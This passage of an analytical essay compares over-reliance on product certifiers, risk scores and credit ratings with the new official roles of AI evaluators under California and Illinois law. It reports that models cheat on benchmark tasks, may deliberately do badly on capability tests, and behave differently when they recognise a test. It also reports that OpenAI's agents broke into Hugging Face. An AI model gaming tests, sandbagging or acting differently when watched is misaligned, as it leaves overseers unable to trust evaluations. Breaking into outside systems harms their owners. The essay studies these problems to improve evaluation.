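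In December 2018, before the final report came out, ministers banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall in England. Someone must still test whether a product is combustible, but manufacturers have much less room to argue that a combustible product is safe as part of a particular wall.

In 2024 the inquiry recommended a more general remedy, in which a new construction regulator would certify products itself and each certificate would include all the test results that supported it. Manufacturers would also have to give the regulator a product's full testing history. The full history matters more, because the supporting results alone would still have omitted the cassette test. The history would have included it, provided that the manufacturer told the truth. The regulator would also have specialist staff, who are more likely to notice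 a bad result than an architect checking one product among hundreds.

The government accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations in February 2025, but objected to having the regulator issue certificates. In its view, a regulator that both certified products and policed their market would have a new conflict of interest. The worry is reasonable, since such a regulator would have to admit its own mistake whenever it acted against a product it had passed. But test histories can be disclosed no matter who issues the certificate. The case for disclosing them rests so far on what the hidden tests would have revealed at Grenfell, rather than on any measured change in what builders choose.

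### Risk scores and the Loomis warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the state's Department of Corrections gave the judge a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. The estimates draw largely on criminal history. Northpointe, which developed the program, treats the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

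In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges may consider the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores has to list these limits and give five written warnings:

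- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors or determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
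- The Department of Corrections was meant to use COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

None of these warnings contains a number, although the court had some available. Studies had put the program's accuracy between 0.50 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A 2010 California study found an accuracy of 0.70 for the program's general reoffending score. This means that, given one person who later reoffended and one who didn't, the program rates the reoffender as riskier about 70% of the time. A judge learns much more from that figure than from a warning that the tool needs monitoring.

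The warning about groups may even mislead, because every estimate of risk, including a judge's hunch from years on the bench, draws on what happened to similar people. The warning omits something more useful, which is how much outcomes vary within a group. Corrections officials gave their own staff more practical guidance and expected them to disagree with the program's score in about 10% of cases.

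Critics thought the warnings would change little. Katherine Freeman objected that the court had offered "only a series of warning labels" to stop judges relying too heavily on the scores. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2017 pointed out that judges couldn't learn from the labels how strong the criticisms of the program were, and that most couldn't work this out for themselves. According to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), law professor Danielle Citron warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School admired the court's detailed analysis, but told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

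The Loomis case shows how hard it is to tell whether a risk score affected a sentence. At sentencing, the trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", which suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. At a later hearing he said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but few people can reliably report what they would have decided without information they had already seen, and a judge defending a sentence has an incentive to believe the score made no difference.

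Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the effect of such warnings in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to decide whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years. The results below come from Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, which has the same title.

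The court's warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, but didn't change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Wording the warnings more plainly made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that machine predictions have low accuracy. Further testing showed participants the prediction from the start, so that they had no earlier decision of their own to stick to, and included more defendants charged with violent crimes, but the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions.

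A changed estimate with an unchanged decision isn't always a failure, as with a juror who learns an expert's error rate. The result of the strongest version, which combined feedback, money for correct answers and striking graphic warnings, is harder to excuse. Participants followed the machine's advice less, but they mostly abandoned it where it was closer to the truth, so the warning made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

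These were laypeople deciding on bail, while the court's warnings are for judges passing sentence. The advice may also have had little influence even without a warning, leaving little over-reliance to correct. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, machine advice had only a small effect on laypeople's predictions. Paying them to be accurate didn't make them follow it more, but paying them to follow it did.

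Evidence from working judges is mixed. In Kentucky, officials added bail recommendations to the risk predictions that judges were already receiving. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the judges' decisions changed although the predictions had not. As with the recognition of DBRS, people had the same information but acted differently once officials added their recognition or recommendation. A recommendation might persuade a judge, but it can also protect the judge from blame, as described earlier.

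Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020, but the judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it useless or a waste of time. The study attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local habits, changes that had weakened the tool, and poor communication with judges. Official backing therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will use an evaluation, let alone rely on it too much, and warnings like Wisconsin's can't affect a judge who never looks at the score.

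### What case records leave out

Inquiries follow disasters, so their records leave out the cases where trusting an evaluator did no harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator passes 10,000 products, 100 of which later do serious harm, and buyers accept every pass without checking. Investigators of any of the 100 disasters will find people who trusted the evaluator blindly. Buyers of the other 9,900 products did the same, but their trust did them no harm and saved them the effort of checking. Whether the buyers over-relied depends on whether they thought the risk was lower than 1%, which an inquiry into a single disaster can't establish.

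The four cases differ in how far they were selected because something had gone wrong. Grenfell is the most affected, because the inquiry began with a catastrophe. The false convictions that Cole and colleagues studied are also failures by definition. The FBI's hair review is less affected, because its staff looked at trials whether or not anyone had shown the verdict to be wrong, though they checked only what the examiners had said. Credit ratings have the most complete record, because every rated bond eventually either pays or defaults. Ospina and Uhlig could therefore measure the losses and show that the downgrades had made them look worse than they were.

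Some failures also go unrecorded. A wrongful conviction may never come to light if nobody kept the hair for a DNA test. Risk scores have this problem when they are too high. If a judge releases someone because of a low score and the person commits a crime, the mistake is public. But a person jailed because of a wrongly high score has no chance to show that they would have stayed out of trouble, so the score is counted as a success or not counted at all.

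## AI evaluators: official roles and actual reliability

AI evaluators have almost no case record yet because most of their official roles begin in 2027 or later. But lawmakers have already defined those roles, so it is possible to compare what official status implies with what evaluators can establish by testing an AI system.

### What each kind of status certifies

An AI evaluator can get official standing, or at least an official role, in several ways. The table shows what each role covers and what the developer gains from a good result.

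| Role | What qualifies the evaluator | What a good result covers | Legal effect for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California independent verification organisation (IVO) | Expertise in assessing AI risks, and independence | The risks the IVO assessed | A court may weigh the audit in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't decide the case |
| California registered auditor | Registration, plus rules on independence and competence | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | None of its own |
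| Illinois annual auditor | "Demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the state's safety act | Meets the duty to have an audit, but gives no immunity |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Independence | The company's safety practices | None |
| EU notified body | Designation by a national authority | Conformity with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Allows the sale of certain systems, though authorities can still act against a dangerous one |
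| Government AI institute | Being part of the government | The results of particular tests | None |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws in September 2026, and neither requires anyone to commission an audit. SB 813 expressly allows developers to release a system without hiring an IVO, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. The state designates an IVO for its expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, but the law doesn't require them to report how often those methods have been wrong. The procedures for suspending an IVO must account for conduct that casts doubt on its competence, which might include repeatedly missing dangers, if someone noticed.

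Earlier drafts of the law would have protected developers far more. One let a company defend itself against a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a licensed body had certified its model. A later draft presumed that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The enacted law contains neither protection. It treats an audit that follows the state's standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, so a jury could hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it.

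The registry law, AB 1405, covers narrower work than its name suggests. A "covered AI audit" checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could do that job fully without testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Registered auditors must tell the state what supports any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods, but this requirement doesn't apply to auditors who make no such claims. Their reports must describe what they left out and any gaps in their evidence. The law requires auditors to give the report to the company but doesn't require them to make it public.

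According to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, California's website must prominently explain that an AI auditor's registration is not an endorsement. Advertisements for covered audits must conspicuously show the auditor's registration number, but the law doesn't require them to repeat the disclaimer, so customers who see only an advertisement may see the number without the warning.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI companies to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028. The rule covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks compliance with the act's main safety section, which requires the company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because each company sets its own danger thresholds in the framework,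 one with lax thresholds could pass by sticking to them.

The Illinois auditor must be competent but doesn't need a licence. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to get an audit, and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly rules out private lawsuits. The audit provisions don't protect a company that passes, but a good audit might still help one accused of misleading the public about its safety, because the act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

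Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft of a federal "Great American AI Act", under which the US government would license IVOs and large developers would hire them. Virginia has ordered officials to study the idea.

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Skipping the audit would not break any law. Europe's AI Act recommends outside evaluation to large developers but does not require it, according to NPR. Notified bodies have a firmer role, but only for certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people from biometric data. Government institutes like CAISI and its British counterpart test powerful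 models but do not approve them, so a published result is not a government clearance.

California may soon give its evaluators much more authority. A state report dated 16 November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that licensed IVOs turn state safety standards into tests, keep assessing the most advanced models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This testing would be compulsory through training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposal would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

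Four outside experts who advised on the report recommended that the state be able to revoke the licence of an IVO that lacks independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also suggested that the state consider assigning IVOs to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. None of this is binding until legislators pass it. If they do, officials could base decisions about a model on an IVO's findings, and errors in those findings would do much more damage than they could under SB 813.

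### Why one model can get three very different scores

METR, a non-profit evaluator, is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating on some tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

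A change in scoring can have such a large effect because METR's result is sometimes an extrapolation. METR fits a curve on which the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each doubling of task length, then finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If a model still succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, that length is greater than any in the data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. The log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), fall from 2.20 to 0.85 over three doublings, or 0.45 per doubling. They reach zero, which is a 50% chance, after another 1.9 doublings:

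8 hours × 2^1.9 ≈ 30 hours

Suppose the model also passed one in ten of the eight-hour tasks by cheating, and the evaluator counts those as successes. The success rate at eight hours rises to 80%. The log-odds now fall by only 0.27 per doubling and reach zero after another 5.1 doublings, at about 280 hours, which is nine times the horizon without those successes.

METR's suite has very few long tasks. More would help, but they are expensive to make because someone has to find out how long a skilled person takes to do them. Either figure alone, "11.3 hours" or "over 270 hours", would give a reader a confident but misleading idea of what METR found.

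Benchmarks can also contain faulty questions. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill, are broken. The effect on a score depends on how the tasks are broken. If a model scores 65% and every broken task rejects correct answers, the model has solved 65 of the 70 sound tasks in every hundred, or 93%. If every broken task accepts wrong answers, 30 of the model's 65 points come from broken tasks, and it has solved only 35 of the 70 sound tasks, or 50%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the score alone.

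### Why a failed attempt proves little

If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it has shown that it can break into that system. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused or deliberately done badly, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

Chance also affects test results. Suppose a model fails at a harmful task in all 60 of an evaluator's attempts. If its true success rate were 5%, it would still fail 60 times in a row almost 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60), so the evaluator can't comfortably rule out a rate that high. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once. More failed attempts would lower the highest plausible rate, but only for the instructions and tools that the evaluator used, and a criminal with a better method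 could get a different result.

Saying that an evaluator found no dangerous capability is very different from saying that the model has none, but a brief news story or a lawmaker's summary can easily replace the first claim with the second. As in the worked example at the start, over-trusting a test misleads people more when a system passes than when it fails.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings evaluators tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem is getting worse because systems made of several interacting agents add new sources of variation.

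### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a fingerprint, which stays the same under examination, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they think nobody is watching.

An evaluator's track record can go out of date if newer systems are more likely to recognise its tests. For example, a test might catch 95% of the dangerous systems that don't recognise it but only 10% of those that do, which is no better than its false alarm rate for safe systems. It would catch 78% of dangerous systems overall if one in five recognised it, but only 27% in a later generation where four in five did.

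If 20% of systems are dangerous, as in the earlier examples, a system that passes would have about a 6% chance of being dangerous in the first generation and 17% in the second, even though the evaluator's skill and the test are the same. Someone who correctly used the old error rate would still be far too reassured about the newer systems. A disclosed error rate for an AI test therefore needs a date and a list of the models tested. This problem is much smaller for drug trials, because patients' bodies don't change from year to year in response to how researchers test drugs.

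Evaluations still have value despite these limits. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research non-profit, called evaluations some of the best evidence the industry has about safety, though he thought it was hard to say at any moment whether they were sufficient. A good evaluation can also find a danger the developer missed, and such a finding doesn't depend on the test having covered everything.

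### Time and measured accuracy

Evaluators often have too little time to do their best work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate its Astra model over five business days, but got four and cut the scope of its assessment. An industry standard that SecureBio follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators commonly get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

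A shorter test misses more flaws, but nobody can yet say how many more, because that requires knowing how often the evaluator catches them. Researchers could measure this with a proficiency test like those for forensic examiners. They would train a hidden flaw into a model, give the model to several evaluators and see who finds it. In a small exercise of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate an error rate, but the exercise suggests that a competent evaluator could be much less accurate with poor access than with good access.

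California's laws don't require IVOs or registered auditors to take such a test, and neither do the audit provisions in Illinois. A reader will therefore learn something about an evaluator's qualifications and independence from its official status, but almost nothing about how often it is right.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Supporters of licensing think that competition between private evaluators can produce better tests than a government could write. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. He wants the government to decide how safe AI systems must be, and licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether a system meets that standard. This would separate technical facts from the political decision about what to require of companies.

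Under his proposal, as Scholl describes it in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses IVOs. A developer that opts in must get certification from one of them, and in return gains partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit. An IVO that fails to deliver the required outcomes can lose its licence.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2023, in which the private regulators could also penalize developers. Hadfield was later one of the four experts who advised California, and the recommendations, like her earlier proposal, rely on licensed private bodies under public standards.

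Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the separation of facts from politics is fanciful. He points out that the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics. His main objection is that developers want quick and cheap approval, so an IVO that does more than the government's minimum will lose customers to one that doesn't. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which had official recognition but still competed to please the banks.

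Scholl also doubts that punishment would restrain a careless IVO. The rating agencies' penalties came late and never threatened their survival. The accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Customers may not demand strict checks either. Someone who buys a building doesn't want it to burn down, but many people harmed by a dangerous AI system might never have bought anything from its developer.

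The ratings model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro gives some support to this worry, because it implies that reputation is a weak safeguard when disasters are rare. In the earlier example, half of bad investments defaulted, and an agency that inflated a rating could expect to lose 45. Suppose instead that a dangerous AI system causes a disaster that people can trace to it only 5% of the time. The expected loss falls tenfold, to 4.5, so a much smaller fee is enough to make dishonesty profitable.

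The analogy with rating agencies has gaps. Rating agencies sold opinions that regulators had written into rules about what funds could buy. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to get an IVO's approval, and it omits the legal protection that Freedman's plan would offer. Developers therefore have much less to gain from a lenient IVO, but also much less reason to hire one at all. The November recommendations would make testing compulsory. IVOs would then have guaranteed customers, as rating agencies did, and Scholl's objection would be much stronger.

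Some evaluators already describe the pressure he predicts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from others. These accounts describe an incentive but don't establish that any evaluator has softened a finding.

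One proposed solution is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. California's experts suggested assigning evaluators to companies. Scholl argued that random assignment would defeat the purpose of the scheme, because an IVO that gets work by lottery has no reason to invent better tests.

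A regulator could make independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete on accuracy instead of price and speed by assigning more work to those that find more planted flaws in a proficiency test. This would work only if the planted flaws resembled real ones closely enough, which is uncertain, and if the regulator had the skill to make them. But it would give the state a reason to revoke an IVO's licence for inaccuracy, which is not among the grounds CalMatters reports (a lack of independence or expertise).

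Better incentives also wouldn't solve the problem of incomplete information. One reader commented under Scholl's article that the rating agencies could at least read the whole loan file, while even an honest AI evaluator sees only part of a model.

Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects legal requirements to encourage another kind of show, in which companies do the minimum and resist deeper changes. Both may be right about different companies, since a legal minimum improves firms that would otherwise do nothing but gives firms that would have done more an excuse to stop there.

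### When a weak audit is worse than none

A weak audit can give false assurance, as Scholl warns in the title, but still do some good. It does net harm only if people respond by dropping other precautions that worked better.

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI systems, 20 are dangerous. Without an audit, customers run their own checks and catch half of the dangerous ones, so ten get through. If a licensed auditor first catches 60% of the dangerous systems, eight remain. If customers keep checking, they catch half of those and four get through. If they trust the auditor and stop checking, all eight get through, which is still fewer than the ten without an audit.

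But if the auditor catches only 40%, 12 dangerous systems remain, and customers who stop checking are worse off than they were with no audit. If they keep checking, six get through, so the audit still helps them.

Whether Scholl's fear is justified therefore depends on how accurate the audits are and how much other caution they displace. Better tests would settle the first question. The second concerns reliance by regulators as well as customers. A state that licenses IVOs might decide it no longer needs its own engineers, and then it could neither check the IVOs' work nor build the proficiency tests to rank them.

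### Evidence of over-reliance on AI evaluators

There appears to be no direct evidence that people over-rely on AI evaluators. This is partly because California has not yet designated any IVOs and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so nobody has had the chance to over-rely on those evaluations. A more fundamental problem is that the evaluators' accuracy is unknown, as it was with court-appointed experts.

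The available surveys and experiments provide only indirect evidence. The Carnegie survey mentioned earlier measured demand for testing rather than trust, and found that roughly three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing for advanced models. Experiments on certification labels for AI systems measured trust, but didn't compare careful evaluations with careless ones. They also used hypothetical labels on ordinary products, while the new laws mostly cover a few very powerful models whose evaluations are read by officials or engineers.

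The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* misreads SB 813, which states that it doesn't require developers to undergo an audit. A reader who believed the headline might assume that every model on sale in California had passed one, which would be over-reliance on an evaluation that never happened. A single headline doesn't show that anyone reasoned this way, and the page's own summary more accurately describes the laws as setting standards for audits.

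The Assembly committee's analysis could mislead readers in a similar way. It called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" who would judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. That was a fair description of the draft in July 2026, but the enacted law requires only expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods. Readers who remember the older description will overestimate what designation means.

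Courts may provide better evidence. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and a case like this could raise the question of what the company's evaluations had shown. SB 813 will also let juries hear about audits that follow the state's standards. The mock trials suggest some reason for concern, because Schweitzer and Saks found that evidence persuades people more when it appears in a trial. But their jurors weren't judging AI audits, and jurors who distrust technology companies might instead dismiss an audit the company paid for.

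Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could bring more evaluations into court. It would make judges apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary took public comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026, and on the usual timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would cover the output of machines, not evaluators' work, but a party who needs to show that a machine is reliable may well submit an evaluator's report, and the judge would have to decide what the report proves.

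The case that people will trust AI evaluators too much currently rests on analogy with rating agencies, forensic laboratories and certification bodies. The analogy is reasonable where the incentives match, as they do when a company chooses and pays its evaluator. It is a weaker guide to what readers will believe. Fingerprint examiners had a century of official praise before researchers tested jurors' faith in them. AI evaluators, by contrast, have gained official roles during a year of public alarm about AI, and many openly describe how little their tests can show. Some officials may therefore ignore good evaluations.

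California's first designations will give researchers a chance to study how official status affects trust in evaluators. An executive order brought forward the deadline for publishing the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Some evaluators will probably have published reports before the state designates them and will keep using the same methods afterwards. Researchers could measure the effect of official status by comparing how insurers, customers and officials treat the same evaluator's reports before and after designation, much as Kisgen and Strahan did when the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency. To find out whether any extra trust is mistaken, they would also need the evaluators' scores on a proficiency test.

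## What AI evaluators disclose and who controls their reports

Officials, insurers and customers mostly learn about an AI evaluation from the evaluator's report. Nobody has measured how accurate the evaluators are, so readers have to judge a report partly by what the evaluator discloses about the work behind it. In 2026 AI companies had a say in much of that disclosure, and evaluators, companies and some former employees argued about how much say the companies should have.

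### What a reader needs

At least seven facts affect how much weight a favourable result deserves:

- The version of the model and the date of the test. Companies keep training their models, so a result for July's version may be wrong about December's.
- The evaluators' access and time. Someone who can study a model's training data and its step-by-step reasoning has more ways to find a flaw than someone who can only send it questions.
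- How hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, which they call elicitation. A model that fails a plain request may succeed with better tools and more attempts.
- How often the method errs, with a range. A catch rate of 60% measured on ten flawed models is much less certain than the same rate measured on 500.
- What the evaluators did not test. A pass on chemistry questions is no evidence about hacking.
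- Who paid, and what other ties the evaluators have to the company or its rivals. A company that pays can also stop paying.
- Who could edit or block the report. A company with that power can remove the findings that would have worried readers most.

Government institutes have started to agree on some of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published good practice on elicitation, keeping logs, and making results comparable. Two evaluators' scores for the same model may differ only because they ran it with different settings or marked its answers differently, and a reader can't rule that out unless both disclose what they did.

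A company that has seen an evaluator's questions could train a model to answer them, even by accident. Evaluators normally reveal their questions to the company when they test a model through its interface. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tried to avoid this by testing Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The pilot relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. The pilot hid each side's secrets from the other, but the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

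Letting companies edit evaluators' reports does a different kind of damage from letting them block reports. In the opening example, an evaluator tests 1,000 systems, 200 of them dangerous, and passes 800, of which 80 are dangerous. If the companies edit the reports to turn half of the flags into passes, another 60 dangerous systems and 40 safe ones appear to pass. The chance that a system with a published pass is dangerous then rises from 10% to almost 16% (140 in 900).

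If the companies instead block every report that flags a system, the published passes are as reliable as before. But 60% of the systems with blocked reports are dangerous, and outsiders can't distinguish them from systems that nobody has evaluated. Announcing every evaluation before it starts would expose the blocking but do nothing about the editing.

### What METR disclosed about its own work

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a contractor examine its internal records, and METR accepted no payment, according to CNBC (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators first had two days on site and that return visits brought the total to six.

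In their August report, they disclosed that with so much material and so little time, they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, added on X that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Those admissions help a reader more than a general warning would, because they indicate which findings to doubt. Readers can be fairly confident about an event that the investigators found and checked themselves, but an event's absence from the report is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen, since an AI agent may have overlooked it. Evaluators who delegate work to AI could help readers further by rechecking a random sample of its summaries by hand and publishing the share that were wrong.

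For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

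METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it acknowledged disagreement and uncertainty within its own team. METR is funded by donations and does not charge for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to bill for model use.

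Readers of the Anthropic assessment therefore know a good deal about how METR worked but have little of the evidence they would need to check its conclusion. Although the redactions may have been justified, they make readers rely more on METR's standing and less on the assessment's content, much as a juror who can't follow the testimony relies on an expert's title. More staff and more days on site might have fixed the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, but they would not have restored the material Anthropic removed.

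### How much the companies may remove

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed it by October, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

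The signatories wanted evaluators to have "full editorial control" and the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors. Evaluators would be able to speak privately with staff and directly to the board. They would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue even if a report was unflattering. Companies would embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with employees.

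Even this letter would leave companies a time-limited right to redact, covering only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Those grounds are mostly reasonable, but a company could describe almost anything about its training methods as intellectual property.

The two companies' public statements sounded close to the letter. According to an opinion piece in Financial Express, Amodei had argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI had called for editorial independence. The actual agreements were more restrictive. In November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, including Transluce and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo's terms appear in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce published its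 own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Data supplied over about 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
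| What the evaluator may disclose about removals | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them significantly | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

All three evaluators kept the right to tell readers when redactions were significant. This is the most valuable term in these agreements because it prevents a company from quietly making a worrying report reassuring by deleting the evidence. The restriction on internal-only models harms the public most, because a company may use such a model for months before releasing it, and outsiders have no other way to learn what it does. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will know things that legislators and customers don't.

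Apollo also can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This restriction makes sense because one employee may be mistaken, but the person best placed to describe a problem may be the only source of information about it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

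Critics complained most about access. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

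Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what further access it requested and which of those requests OpenAI declined. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than what METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its post is titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and the pilot may well grow. For now, though, readers who take "embedded" to mean that assessors can move freely around the company will give the reports too much weight.

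### The dismissals at OpenAI

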